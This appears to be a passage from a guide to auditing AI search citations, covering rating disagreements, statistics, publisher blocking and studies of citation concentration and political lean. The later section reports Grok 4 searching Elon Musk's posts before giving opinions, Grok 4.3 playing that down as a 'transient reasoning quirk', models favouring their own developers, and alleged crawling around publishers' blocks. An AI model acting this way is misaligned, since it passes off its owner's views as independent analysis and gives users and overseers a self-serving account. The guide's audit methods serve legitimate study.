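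MBFC also rates factual reporting, and Wikipedia's editors maintain a list of "perennial sources", which they label generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable or deprecated after public discussion. Minici and colleagues used both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's sources were slightly less factual than those of Google News by MBFC's ratings (p = 0.047), but more reliable by Wikipedia's list (p < 0.001). Judging from the reported statistics, MBFC rated about 4,700 of the 5,446 results and Wikipedia's list covered about 3,050, so the two comparisons rest partly on different pages. The MBFC result was also borderline, and neither result alone is enough to draw a conclusion about Claude.

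Lin and colleagues compared six sets of reliability ratings and found pairwise correlations from 0.32 to 0.86. They read this as substantial agreement, which is fair for most pairs, but some outlets get very different scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, MBFC gave the left-wing site Common Dreams 0.75 and a group of fact-checkers gave it 0.03. They combined the ratings into one score for 11,520 domains, filling gaps with statistical estimates. They had to leave NewsGuard's ratings out of the published version because the company does not allow them to be shared.

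Cut-offs make the disagreements worse. A cut-off of 0.60 classes 80% of the fact-checkers' domains as low quality, but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, another rating company. NewsGuard gave Fox News 0.57, below the company's own cut-off, but Fox's combined score of 0.53 was above the cut-off of 0.50 that Yang used. So a citation to Fox would count as unreliable in one audit and high-quality in another. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) warn against binary labels because changes to NewsGuard's database can move outlets across the cut-off. Auditors can avoid both problems by averaging the full scores.

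### The dispute over NewsGuard

Conservative critics say NewsGuard favors the left. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, found that outlets AllSides labels as left averaged 93 on NewsGuard's scale, while those it labels as right averaged 66, according to NewsBusters' *NewsGuard Leaves USA Today's Perfect Score Unchanged*. The Center repeated the analysis a year later and got 91 and 66, the *Washington Examiner* reported. The *Washington Free Beacon* counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who had given money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six who had given to Republicans.

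The dispute over NewsGuard's ratings has also reached the courts. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded NewsGuard's records. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier said NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling the demand retaliation for its journalism. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC dropped the demand in April, after a settlement that bars three large advertising groups from using such ratings to direct clients' spending unless the client asks. A judge refused to block the FTC's restrictions for now. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360 reported that the appeals court questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the FTC had caused.

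NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical. Its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) points out that Fox News outscores MSNBC and that the conservative Daily Caller outscores the liberal Daily Kos. It adds that Consortium News, a left-wing site, sued NewsGuard for defamation and lost.

A few chosen pairs can't show that the average gap is fair, but the gap doesn't prove bias either, because right-leaning outlets might meet the criteria less often. The best evidence comes from Lühring and colleagues, who studied ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), a summary from Lühring's institute, the database misses almost no US, British or German news site with substantial traffic, and the sites it does miss don't lean to one side. Bias in choosing which sites to rate is therefore unlikely. Lühring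 attributes the gap to the large number of small, highly partisan US sites on the right that lack editorial standards. The study is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, since it judged outlets by NewsGuard's own criteria. Agreement with other raters is some evidence that the scores are fair, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to all the raters would remain in their combined score. A more direct test would have raters score articles without knowing which outlet published them.

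MBFC's list of low-credibility sites includes more from the right than from the left. In *About This Data*, MBFC says it applies one method to every source and attributes the imbalance to the sites people submit, partisan disinformation networks and editorial positions that reject science. If submissions influence the list, its totals are a poor estimate of how many unreliable sites each side has.

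This dispute matters for audits of agents because right-leaning outlets tend to receive lower reliability ratings. An agent that favors highly rated outlets will therefore cite fewer right-leaning ones, even if it doesn't select for political lean. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) scores each cited domain on both measures, using NewsGuard for reliability and DomainDemo for lean. An auditor with both scores can compare left- and right-leaning outlets of similar reliability, then repeat the comparison with a different rater.

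### Sites without a rating

Most of the websites that agents cite are not news outlets, and many have no rating. Yang found that news sites received 9% of the citations in his data. Almost all of those citations (98.6%) had a lean score, but only 80.8% had a quality score. A finding about the political lean of AI search may therefore cover less than a tenth of the citations. The gaps in ratings are larger on social media. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found a NewsGuard score for 16% of the posts that contained links and an MBFC lean rating for 13.6%.

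Auditors usually drop unrated sites, which assumes that they resemble the rated ones. Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 citations have lean scores, on a scale from −1 to +1, that average −0.20. Dropping the other 40 leaves the average at −0.20, while scoring them as zero moves it to −0.12. If those 40 all came from sites at the same extreme, the true average would be −0.52 or +0.28. The range between those two figures is far wider than the realistic one, but it shows how much the answer depends on the missing scores. Rating a random sample of the unrated sites by hand would narrow it.

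Treating a missing rating as a good one is riskier. Lin and colleagues wanted to include an index that lists only unreliable sites, so they gave every site missing from it a perfect score of 1. Those sites included whatdoesitmean.com, which MBFC scored at 0.11 and the fact-checkers at 0.

### Error bars from whole questions

Citations from one question are not independent because they come from the same few searches on the same subject. If the first cited page leans left, the next one is more likely to lean left too. An auditor who treats 100 citations as 100 separate pieces of evidence will be too confident.

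In a hypothetical audit, an agent answers 20 questions with five citations each. It cites only left-leaning outlets on 13 questions and only right-leaning outlets on the other seven, so left-leaning outlets receive 65% of the citations. If the citations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 56% to 74%, which would be clear evidence of a left lean. But the five citations for each question always agree, so the auditor has only 20 independent observations. The interval is then about 45% to 85%, and an even split is still plausible.

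Real citations from the same question agree only partly. A standard formula accounts for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of citations per question and ρ is the correlation between citations from the same question. With five citations per question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 100 citations are worth about 33 independent ones.

Auditors can get the right interval without estimating that correlation by resampling whole questions, which is called the cluster bootstrap. The auditor draws 20 questions at random from the 20, putting each one back so that some repeat and others are left out, and keeps all the citations (and any repeated runs) for each question drawn. The auditor then recalculates the average lean or HHI and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If two agents answered the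 same questions, the auditor uses the same draw for both and calculates the difference between them, which removes the variation from some questions being more partisan than others. This method tends to undercount distinct sources because each draw leaves out about 36% of the questions. Drawing smaller sets of questions without putting any back works better for those counts.

Minici and colleagues handled the problem with a mixed-effects model, which gives each topic its own average before comparing the systems. This can strengthen a finding as well as weaken it. The p-value for the finding that GPT-4o mini spread its attention less equally than Google News fell from 0.03 to 0.007, because every system had answered the same questions and the mixed-effects model could account for differences between topics. But the 504 answers covered 24 topics over seven days, so generalizing to other subjects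 would take more topics rather than more days.

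## Counting what AI search cites, 2023 to spring 2026

The first audits of AI search tested whether its citations were real and supported the text. Grossman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang in which a quarter of the citations in AI search answers did not support the sentence they followed.

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI tools could trace a passage to the article it came from. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers, gave every excerpt to eight tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. For every excerpt, an ordinary Google search returned the original article within its first three results. The AI tools often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. They also invented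 links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. These copies affect any count of sources, because a link to a newspaper's article on Yahoo counts as a citation of Yahoo.

The Tow Center chose the articles for its test, so the results could not show which outlets a tool would pick on its own. Starting in 2025, researchers studied this by collecting thousands of the tools' answers and counting the websites they linked to.

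### Citations in real conversations

Yang used conversations from the AI Search Arena, a website where people ask two AI models the same question and choose the better answer. Between March and May 2025, 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave about 65,000 answers containing 366,087 citations. News sites received 19% of the citations from OpenAI's models and 8% of those from the other two companies' models.

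| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 7,643 | 5,396 | 19,826 |
| Different outlets | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share going to the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Share going to left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Share going to right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Share going to high-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

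OpenAI's models cited two news agencies most heavily: Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press (AP) received 12.2%. Perplexity's citations were more concentrated than Google's by the Gini coefficient, even though its top 20 outlets had a smaller share. Yang attributes this to the many outlets that Perplexity cited only once or twice. These rarely cited outlets barely affect the effective number of outlets (1/HHI). Based on the published shares, that number is about 12 for OpenAI, at least 80 for Google and at least 90 for Perplexity.

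In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the political lean nor the quality of the cited outlets had a detectable effect on the user's choice.

### Comparisons with conventional search

The Arena data contain no ordinary search results, so they cannot show whether a search engine would have produced a similar list. Minici and colleagues used Google News as a baseline. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs.

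Google News averaged 19.8 outlets per topic, Gemini 15.2, Claude 13.1 and GPT-4o mini 11.1. The difference between Gemini and Google News could have been due to chance. Only GPT-4o mini clearly spread its links less equally than Google News, with a Gini coefficient of 0.78 compared with 0.61. Claude linked more often to official bodies and campaign groups, such as the White House and the American Civil Liberties Union. Telling the agents about the user's wealth, sex, age or politics did not significantly change these findings.

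The request for ten articles limits what the study can show about ordinary use. An agent that has to provide ten articles may choose differently from one that needs three links to support an answer.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader set of 55,936 queries. Most were questions that Google suggests to people who search for trending topics, and the rest included the trending terms themselves and 2,281 controversial questions from Quora. Entertainment was the largest category, at 27%. The researchers ran the queries on six AI search engines and on Google and Bing. An AI answer linked to 3.4 domains on average, while a first page of ordinary results had 7.3. Grok gave no links in 82% of its answers, and Gemini gave none in 38%.

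Across all the queries, 37% of the domains appeared only in AI answers, 38% in both AI answers and ordinary results, and the remaining quarter only in ordinary results. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that AI search draws on more diverse sources. The figures show that AI search finds different sites, but they are weak evidence of greater diversity because the study compares six AI engines with two conventional ones, and any six engines would find many sites that two others missed. Microsoft's Copilot alone supplied almost half of the AI citations.

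The Gini coefficients in the same study are a better test because they treat each engine separately. All six AI engines had lower coefficients than Google and Bing. The difference was statistically clear for Gemini and Grok against both conventional engines, and for ChatGPT against Google. For the other three AI engines, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Gemini and Grok also gave the fewest links, which the researchers suspect partly explains their low coefficients.

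Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025. Gemini returned an average of 9.7 sources, Google's AI Overviews 9.2 and ordinary Google Search 8.8. Despite their similar length, the lists had little in common. On average, 18% of the pages in either the AI Overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. The figure was 16% for Gemini and ordinary search, and 11% for Gemini and AI Overviews.

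Both AI products relied less on popular websites than ordinary search did. The 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of ordinary results, 36.5% of the sources in AI Overviews and 27.9% of Gemini's. The gap was wider for the first source listed. Those sites came first for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Government and educational sites also appeared less often in the AI products, while YouTube, which Google owns, appeared more often.

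Less popular sites can be good sources, but the results for politics were less encouraging. When Grossman and colleagues asked what members of Congress and their defeated opponents were known for, Gemini and AI Overviews both cited government sites such as congress.gov less often than ordinary search did. Gemini more often cited Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. Sites with medium or low credibility ratings made up 15.0% of Gemini's sources, 11.4% of those in AI Overviews and 10.6% of those in ordinary results. Only about half of the sources had a rating, so the small difference between AI Overviews and ordinary search may not be meaningful.

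### Publishers that block AI and publishers with deals

Gemini's shift away from popular sites is partly due to some of them blocking Google-Extended. Gemini never cited the 21 publishers that block it, or Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Yelp and Tripadvisor, which also block it. Anyone who counts citations without accounting for blocking could mistake these sites' decisions for a preference in the model.

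Grossman and colleagues found that sites that block Google-Extended were less likely to appear in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, even after adjusting for popularity and subject. The block isn't supposed to affect AI Overviews, which can use any page that Google Search can. The reason is unclear, but sites that block AI may differ from others in ways the adjustment missed, such as having paywalls.

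The effect of blocking on a country's news is clearest in a British study. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools in October and November 2025 and analyzed more than 2,500 links. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, the UK's most widely used and trusted news outlet, while the other two tools cited it more than any other outlet. The table combines IPPR's figures for answers with the shares of links reported by Tobitt (2026) in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*.

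| Tool | Most-cited outlet | Share of answers citing it | Share of links to news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 53% | 37% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |

The Guardian appeared in more of ChatGPT's answers than Gemini's (first column), but it had a smaller share of ChatGPT's links (second column) because ChatGPT linked to other publishers more often. The first column is a better guide to how often users encounter an outlet, and the second to how far it dominates its competitors.

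The BBC tries to stop AI companies from using its content. OpenAI said it respects that choice, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. Perplexity cited the BBC anyway. Tobitt reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity says it respects them and has changed its agreements with outside crawling companies to make sure they do too. The BBC could not leave AI Overviews without losing visibility in Google Search. In January 2026 the UK's competition regulator said publishers should be able to leave without that loss, and Google said it was exploring an option to allow this.

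Licensing deals may have the opposite effect to blocking. OpenAI pays The Guardian to use its journalism in ChatGPT. By spring 2025, OpenAI also had agreements with the AP, the Financial Times, Axios, Time and the owner of El País, and all five outlets were among the six that its models cited most in Yang's data. This is consistent with an effect, but The Wall Street Journal, whose owner also had a deal, was not in the top 20. The Guardian was Gemini's top source too, and its deal with OpenAI cannot explain that. It has no paywall, so with the BBC missing it may have been the largest British newsroom that both tools could read freely.

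Even if licensing deals raise citations, counting them cannot show how. A deal might give the agent access to articles it could not otherwise read, or the company might rank its partners higher, which would worry competitors much more. Comparing citations before and after a deal, with similar unlicensed outlets as controls, would at least show whether the deal made a difference. The Tow Center found that deals did not guarantee accurate citation.

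Paywalls can also move credit from one outlet to another. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) asked four inexpensive models with web search about the subjects of 140 Canadian news articles. Their answers included the distinctive reporting from 64% of the paywalled articles and 70% of the free ones. The models could usually find a free version of the story elsewhere, so a link might credit an outlet that had only repeated it.

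The Canadian results also depend heavily on what counts as credit. Gemini linked to a Canadian news site in 69% of its answers but named a Canadian source in the text of only 2%. ChatGPT linked to a Canadian news site in 29% of its answers and named a Canadian source in 54%. Gemini therefore ranks first of the four models by links but last by names. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, each model named the outlet in at least 74% of answers. Bridgman and Owen also rank individual outlets, with CBC News first, but they ran those tests with web search turned off, so the ranking doesn't show which outlets the models choose when they search.

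### Why some studies find more diversity and others less

A further comparison suggests that AI search narrows the range of news sources. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, Nielsen used IPPR's figures to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, for each of four AI tools. He compared the results with 2017 UK data on how people reached online news. All four tools were far more concentrated than search engines, social media, news aggregators or direct visits to news sites. The BBC's 41% share of links in AI Overviews would by itself give an HHI of 0.17.

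Nielsen warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because the 2017 data mostly track what real people read, while IPPR's questions were hypothetical. Readers also have different favorite outlets, which spreads out their combined visits. If they all use the same AI tool, one system selects sources for everyone, so some of the extra concentration may be real.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared AI citations of news outlets with current web traffic to those outlets and found the citations 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated. Some of the citations came from the AI Search Arena, so this result is not fully independent of Yang's.

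| Study | Questions | Baseline | Result for AI search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minici and colleagues | Latest news on 24 topics | Google News | Fewer outlets per topic |
| Nielsen | 100 UK news questions | UK news use in 2017 | More concentrated |
| Carragher | Mixed questions, news citations only | Visits to news sites | More concentrated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly general questions | Google and Bing | Fewer domains per answer, lower Gini overall |
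| Grossman and colleagues | General questions | Google Search | More use of less popular sites |

Differences between models do not explain the disagreement. OpenAI's models had the most concentrated citations in both Yang's data and Minici and colleagues' data, but Zhang and colleagues found ChatGPT less concentrated than Google. The studies used different model versions, but they also differed in almost every other way.

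The unit of counting explains part of the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' data, AI search looks narrower in each answer but broader over thousands of answers. Both can be true because an agent could give every user three links but vary them widely from question to question, so that each user sees few sites while the agent cites many overall.

The type of question probably matters more. The three studies that counted only news found AI search narrower, while the two that counted all kinds of websites found a wider spread or more use of less popular sites. AI search can draw on thousands of specialist sites for a question about a phone or a film, but may repeatedly use Reuters and the AP for a question about today's news. But the studies' baselines differed along with their questions, so the two effects can't be separated using the table. Zhang and colleagues could test this by recalculating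 the Gini coefficients for the 2,675 news domains in their results.

### The dispute over left-leaning citations

Yang describes a pronounced liberal bias in AI citations. Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini and Claude cited outlets slightly to the right of those in Google News, while Gemini cited outlets slightly to the left. The differences were no more than about 0.2 points on a scale from −3 to +3.

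Different baselines explain most of this conflict. Yang compared outlets with the zero point of a lean scale, while Minici and colleagues compared them with Google News. Google's own news results leaned left when Trielli and Diakopoulos audited them, so an agent can be both left of zero and right of Google News. The two studies agree on the order of the companies, from OpenAI, whose models cite the least left-leaning outlets, to Google, whose models cite the most left-leaning. Yang also cites an audit by Jaidka and Furniturewala of more than 80,000 queries in 11 countries, in which a search tool built on GPT-4o leaned slightly less to the left than Google News.

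Zhang and colleagues found that all eight systems they tested, including Google and Bing, leaned left on average. A left lean in AI citations may therefore be largely carried over from conventional search. These results cover only the domains MBFC had rated, which made up 9% to 29% of the total, depending on the engine. MBFC had also rated about a fifth of the domains in *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which compares AI Overviews with ordinary Google results.

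Yang's cut-offs of −0.33 and +0.33 also make it easier for an outlet to count as left-leaning than right-leaning, because Democrats in the DomainDemo panel shared more domains than Republicans did. After adjusting for that difference, an outlet counts as left-leaning if its share of Democrats' links is at least about 1.4 times its share of Republicans' links. It counts as right-leaning only if its share of Republicans' links is at least about 2.7 times its share of Democrats' links.

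The scores come from American voters, which is also a problem for rating foreign outlets. Yang's study counts El País, Le Monde, the Russian business site RBC and the Chinese portal Sina as left-leaning, but a link to RBC does not necessarily give a Russian user a liberal view. El País, Le Monde and RBC account for 3.9 of the 14.5 percentage points of left-leaning citations from OpenAI's models. After adjusting for the question and the model, the left-leaning share was about ten points higher for users in Mexico and Russia than for users in the United States.

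The questions can also create a lean. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* reports that the lean scores of sources cited by two GPT search models were distributed in a way consistent with Yang's findings. But the distribution peaks at −0.3, the score of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the researchers asked the models about claims PolitiFact had checked. Yang's cut-offs would also put PolitiFact in the center.

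These problems weaken the claim of a pronounced liberal bias, but they do not explain why right-leaning outlets received so few citations. No right-leaning outlet is among the 20 that any of the three companies cited most. Reliability may be part of the reason, since at least 89.7% of each company's news citations went to outlets with high quality ratings, and right-leaning outlets tend to have lower ratings. The counts support a narrower conclusion than Yang's. AI search rarely cites right-leaning news outlets, but there is little evidence that it leans further left than Google.

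### Different causes behind the same count

Yang suggests that the patterns come mainly from the AI systems, because they remained after he adjusted for question type and topic. He acknowledges that he cannot tell which part of a system is responsible. Adjusting for the question does not remove the influence of the search tool or the pages available to it.

*The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) compared the results of four search engines. Google and Bing returned more left-leaning than right-leaning sources. For queries about topics, Mojeek and Yandex returned nearly twice as many right-leaning sources as left-leaning ones. The same model could therefore cite very different outlets depending on which search engine it used.

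Models from the same company cite similar outlets. In Yang's data, the cosine similarity between their news citations was 0.82 to 0.99, compared with 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different companies. A shared search tool would produce that pattern, but so would shared training or licensing deals.

It is just as hard to explain why an outlet is missing from the citations. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), an AI system with web search answered 287 questions in Iceland without citing RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The count cannot show whether RÚV was missing because of blocking, the search tool or the model.

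The same problem affects measurements of political lean. Suppose 70% of an agent's news citations go to left-leaning outlets. A model that picks at random from results that are 70% left-leaning would produce that figure, and so would a model that favors left-leaning outlets in a balanced set of results. Changing the search tool might fix the first case but not the second. To tell them apart, an auditor needs the full list of results the agent received, including those it did not cite.

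## Grok 4 and the searches for Elon Musk's opinions, July 2025

A complete list of search results may not reveal a bias that came from the agent's own query. This problem arose with Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released on July 9, 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions that didn't mention him.

### What Grok searched for

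MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting the behavior first. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, heard about it from Howard but traced it back to an X user called @micah_erfan. Willison bought a subscription and reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. His prompt was "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." Grok searched for Musk's stance on the conflict and then sent this query to X:

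from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)

The first term limits the search to posts from Musk's account. Together the two searches returned ten web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

Howard asked nearly the same question and found that 54 of Grok's 64 citations were about Musk's views. According to HyperAI's *Grok Responds to Israel-Palestine Conflict, Cites 54 Elon Musk Views*, the video of the run shows Grok looking up Musk's posts, then web pages about his opinions, and adding a few other perspectives only at the end.

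Journalists found the same behavior on other topics. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that TechCrunch saw it with abortion and US immigration. The immigration answer included a section on how it aligned with Musk's views. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that Grok also consulted Musk's posts when asked "Should we colonize Mars?" When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok checked the polls and then Musk's posts. It found nothing recent from him about the race, but noted that one candidate's minimum-wage plan might conflict with Musk's vision.

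Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked harmless questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives the example of a question about the best type of mango, and AFP found that most of its questions produced no reference to Musk. Even the Israel question didn't always lead Grok to search for his views. In one run Willison cites, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

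### Why it searched for Musk

The simplest explanation would be an instruction from xAI. Grok's system prompt had contained a similar one in February 2025, when users found a line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer said an employee had added the line without Musk's involvement, and the company removed it. But when Willison asked Grok 4 for its system prompt, the text did not mention Musk. It told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. This doesn't rule out a hidden instruction, since Willison also noted that xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July on prompt text that was missing from its published prompts.

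The behavior may also have come from training. In The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, the software architect Tim Kellogg said it seemed "baked into the core of Grok", unlike earlier problems that came from the system prompt. In the same article, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested that Grok treated "Who do you support?" as a question about xAI's leadership. Willison similarly guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

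Willison tested this by changing "who do you support" to "who should one support". Grok ran three web searches and two X searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments, apparently without looking up Musk. A single run is weak evidence. If the original wording led to a Musk search three times out of four, there would be a one in four chance of seeing no such search in a single run, even if the new wording made no difference.

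On July 15, xAI gave an explanation close to Willison's and Ringer's. It said that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI had an interest in describing the behavior as an accident, but its account fits the reasoning that users had seen, such as a line Engadget quotes: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". The explanation is also compatible with Kellogg's, because something in training must have made the model substitute its owner's opinion for its own.

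xAI first changed the system prompt. By July 13 it said that taking preferences from its developers' public statements was not the right policy for a "truth-seeking AI", and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", The Decoder reports. Two days later it added a line requiring independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to Willison (2025), a separate change told Grok to avoid searching at all when a question concerned its own identity or preferences.

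Outside researchers do not seem to have published a controlled retest. elifuzz (2026), an online archive of system prompts, has a Grok 4.2 prompt from February 2026 that still forbids searching for Musk's beliefs when a user asks for a personal opinion on a contentious topic, unless the topic requires a search. xAI may have kept the line because the model still needed it or as a precaution. An auditor could test whether the model still needs it by asking the same questions through xAI's programming interface (API) without that line, assuming xAI adds no hidden instructions there.

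In November 2025, the version of Grok that replies publicly on X said Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The private chatbot said James had the better physique, according to The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*. The questions named Musk, so the answers don't show whether Grok had stopped searching for his opinions unprompted, but they do show that auditors can't test one version of Grok in place of another.

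### What a tally of outlets would miss

Suppose an agent searches for Musk's opinion on tariffs and cites ten articles about it from ten outlets. Five of the outlets have a lean score of −0.5 and five have +0.5. The effective number of sources is ten and the average lean is zero, so the citations look diverse and balanced, although all ten articles describe one man's opinion.

Musk's own posts would be just as hard to notice, because a count by domain groups them under x.com with everyone else's, including his critics'. Grok also cites X so often for other reasons that a few more links would hardly stand out. In the conversations collected for *ShareChat* (2025), it cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia, its next most common source, 12,507 times.

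Comparing the citations with the returned results wouldn't help either, because Grok's own query had already filled those results with Musk's views.

### A test for favoring one person

An auditor can turn the Grok case into a general test by running many prompts, each in a new chat without stored memories. A run counts as a hit if the agent searches for a particular person the prompt did not mention. Counting runs is safer than counting queries, since one run can contain several near-identical queries. The auditor should also save the search tool's settings, because a name may appear there instead of in the query. For example, the Grok 4.2 prompt describes an X search with a separate field for usernames.

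The prompts should cover both contested and neutral topics. If six of 50 runs on contested topics are hits and none of 50 on neutral topics are, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true hit rate were the same for both, all six hits would fall on contested topics only about 1.3% of the time.

That difference would still not prove favoritism. Musk is famous, has strong opinions on many political questions and runs a rocket company that wants to settle Mars, so any agent might reasonably look him up for AFP's Mars question. The auditor therefore needs to count searches for other people as well, including equally prominent ones and the heads of rival AI companies, and give the same prompts to agents from other developers. Here are some hypothetical results for Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive:

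| Agent | Runs with a search for Musk | Runs with a search for Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 2% |
| Claude | 12% | 4% |

Grok searches for Musk 28 percentage points more often than for Altman. For Claude, which neither man's company makes, the gap is 8 points. That gap is a rough estimate of how much more relevant Musk is to these prompts, and subtracting it leaves 20 points that fame and relevance don't explain.

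Each prompt should also come in several wordings. One might ask whom the agent supports, another whom a person should support, and a third what each side wants. If the agent searches for Musk's views only with the first wording, it is probably looking for a substitute for its own opinion. If it also does so with the third, the problem is more serious, because people ask agents for facts far more often than they ask whom the agent supports.

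Changing the model's stated identity could help separate the explanations. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that, in word-association tests, models linked positive words with their own companies and chief executives more than with competitors'. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preference followed the false identity. An auditor could tell Grok that OpenAI had built it and repeat the Israel question. If Grok then searched for Altman's views, that would suggest it infers whose view to adopt from its stated identity, while continued searches for Musk's would point to something more specific in its training. Word associations are very different from web searches, so the earlier result doesn't show which would happen.

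Testing identities this way requires the API, but the main test should use the product that people use. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 shopping questions to the ChatGPT website and, a fraction of a second later, to OpenAI's API. The two answers to each question shared only 12% of their cited domains on average. Repeating the questions on the website raised the average number of domains seen per question from 2.65 after one request to 5.56 after three.

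A model that learned Musk's opinions in training could follow them without searching, so an instruction not to search might remove the evidence of his influence without changing the answers. The auditor should therefore record the answers as well as the searches, and check whether the answers move away from Musk's positions when the searches stop.

### How many runs are enough

If an auditor runs the test 50 times without a hit, the behavior may still exist. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no hits in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

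(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a search never appears in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is about 6% after 50 runs without a hit and about 1% after 300. The approximation is too high for small samples, but the exact limit for ten runs is still 26%. A journalist who tries ten harmless questions and sees no search for Musk has therefore shown only that such searches are not very common.

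The rule assumes independent runs, so running thirty questions ten times each provides fewer than 300 independent observations. Resampling whole questions can't correct for this, because if no run triggered the search, every resample will also contain only zeros. A cautious auditor can treat each question as one observation and conclude that up to about 10% of similar questions might trigger the search.

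### Developers' reputations and their own websites

Later studies have tested whether models favor their developers in other ways. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for their views in 25 ways. Other models scored how favorable each response was. Finke and Casper estimated how much more favorably models responded to stories about their own company, after adjusting for how positive each model was in general and how damaging each story was. This is a fuller version of the subtraction in the Musk and Altman example. On their partiality scale, 0 means equal treatment, and 1 means entirely favorable responses about the model's own company and entirely unfavorable ones about others.

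| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

One of the stories was a blog post about Grok's searches for Musk's views. When asked how a user should respond to the post, Grok 4.3 recommended no changes and called the behavior a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had fixed. Finke and Casper chose this response as an extreme example, so it isn't typical. At all four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial. The newer models may have improved, or they may be better at recognizing a test.

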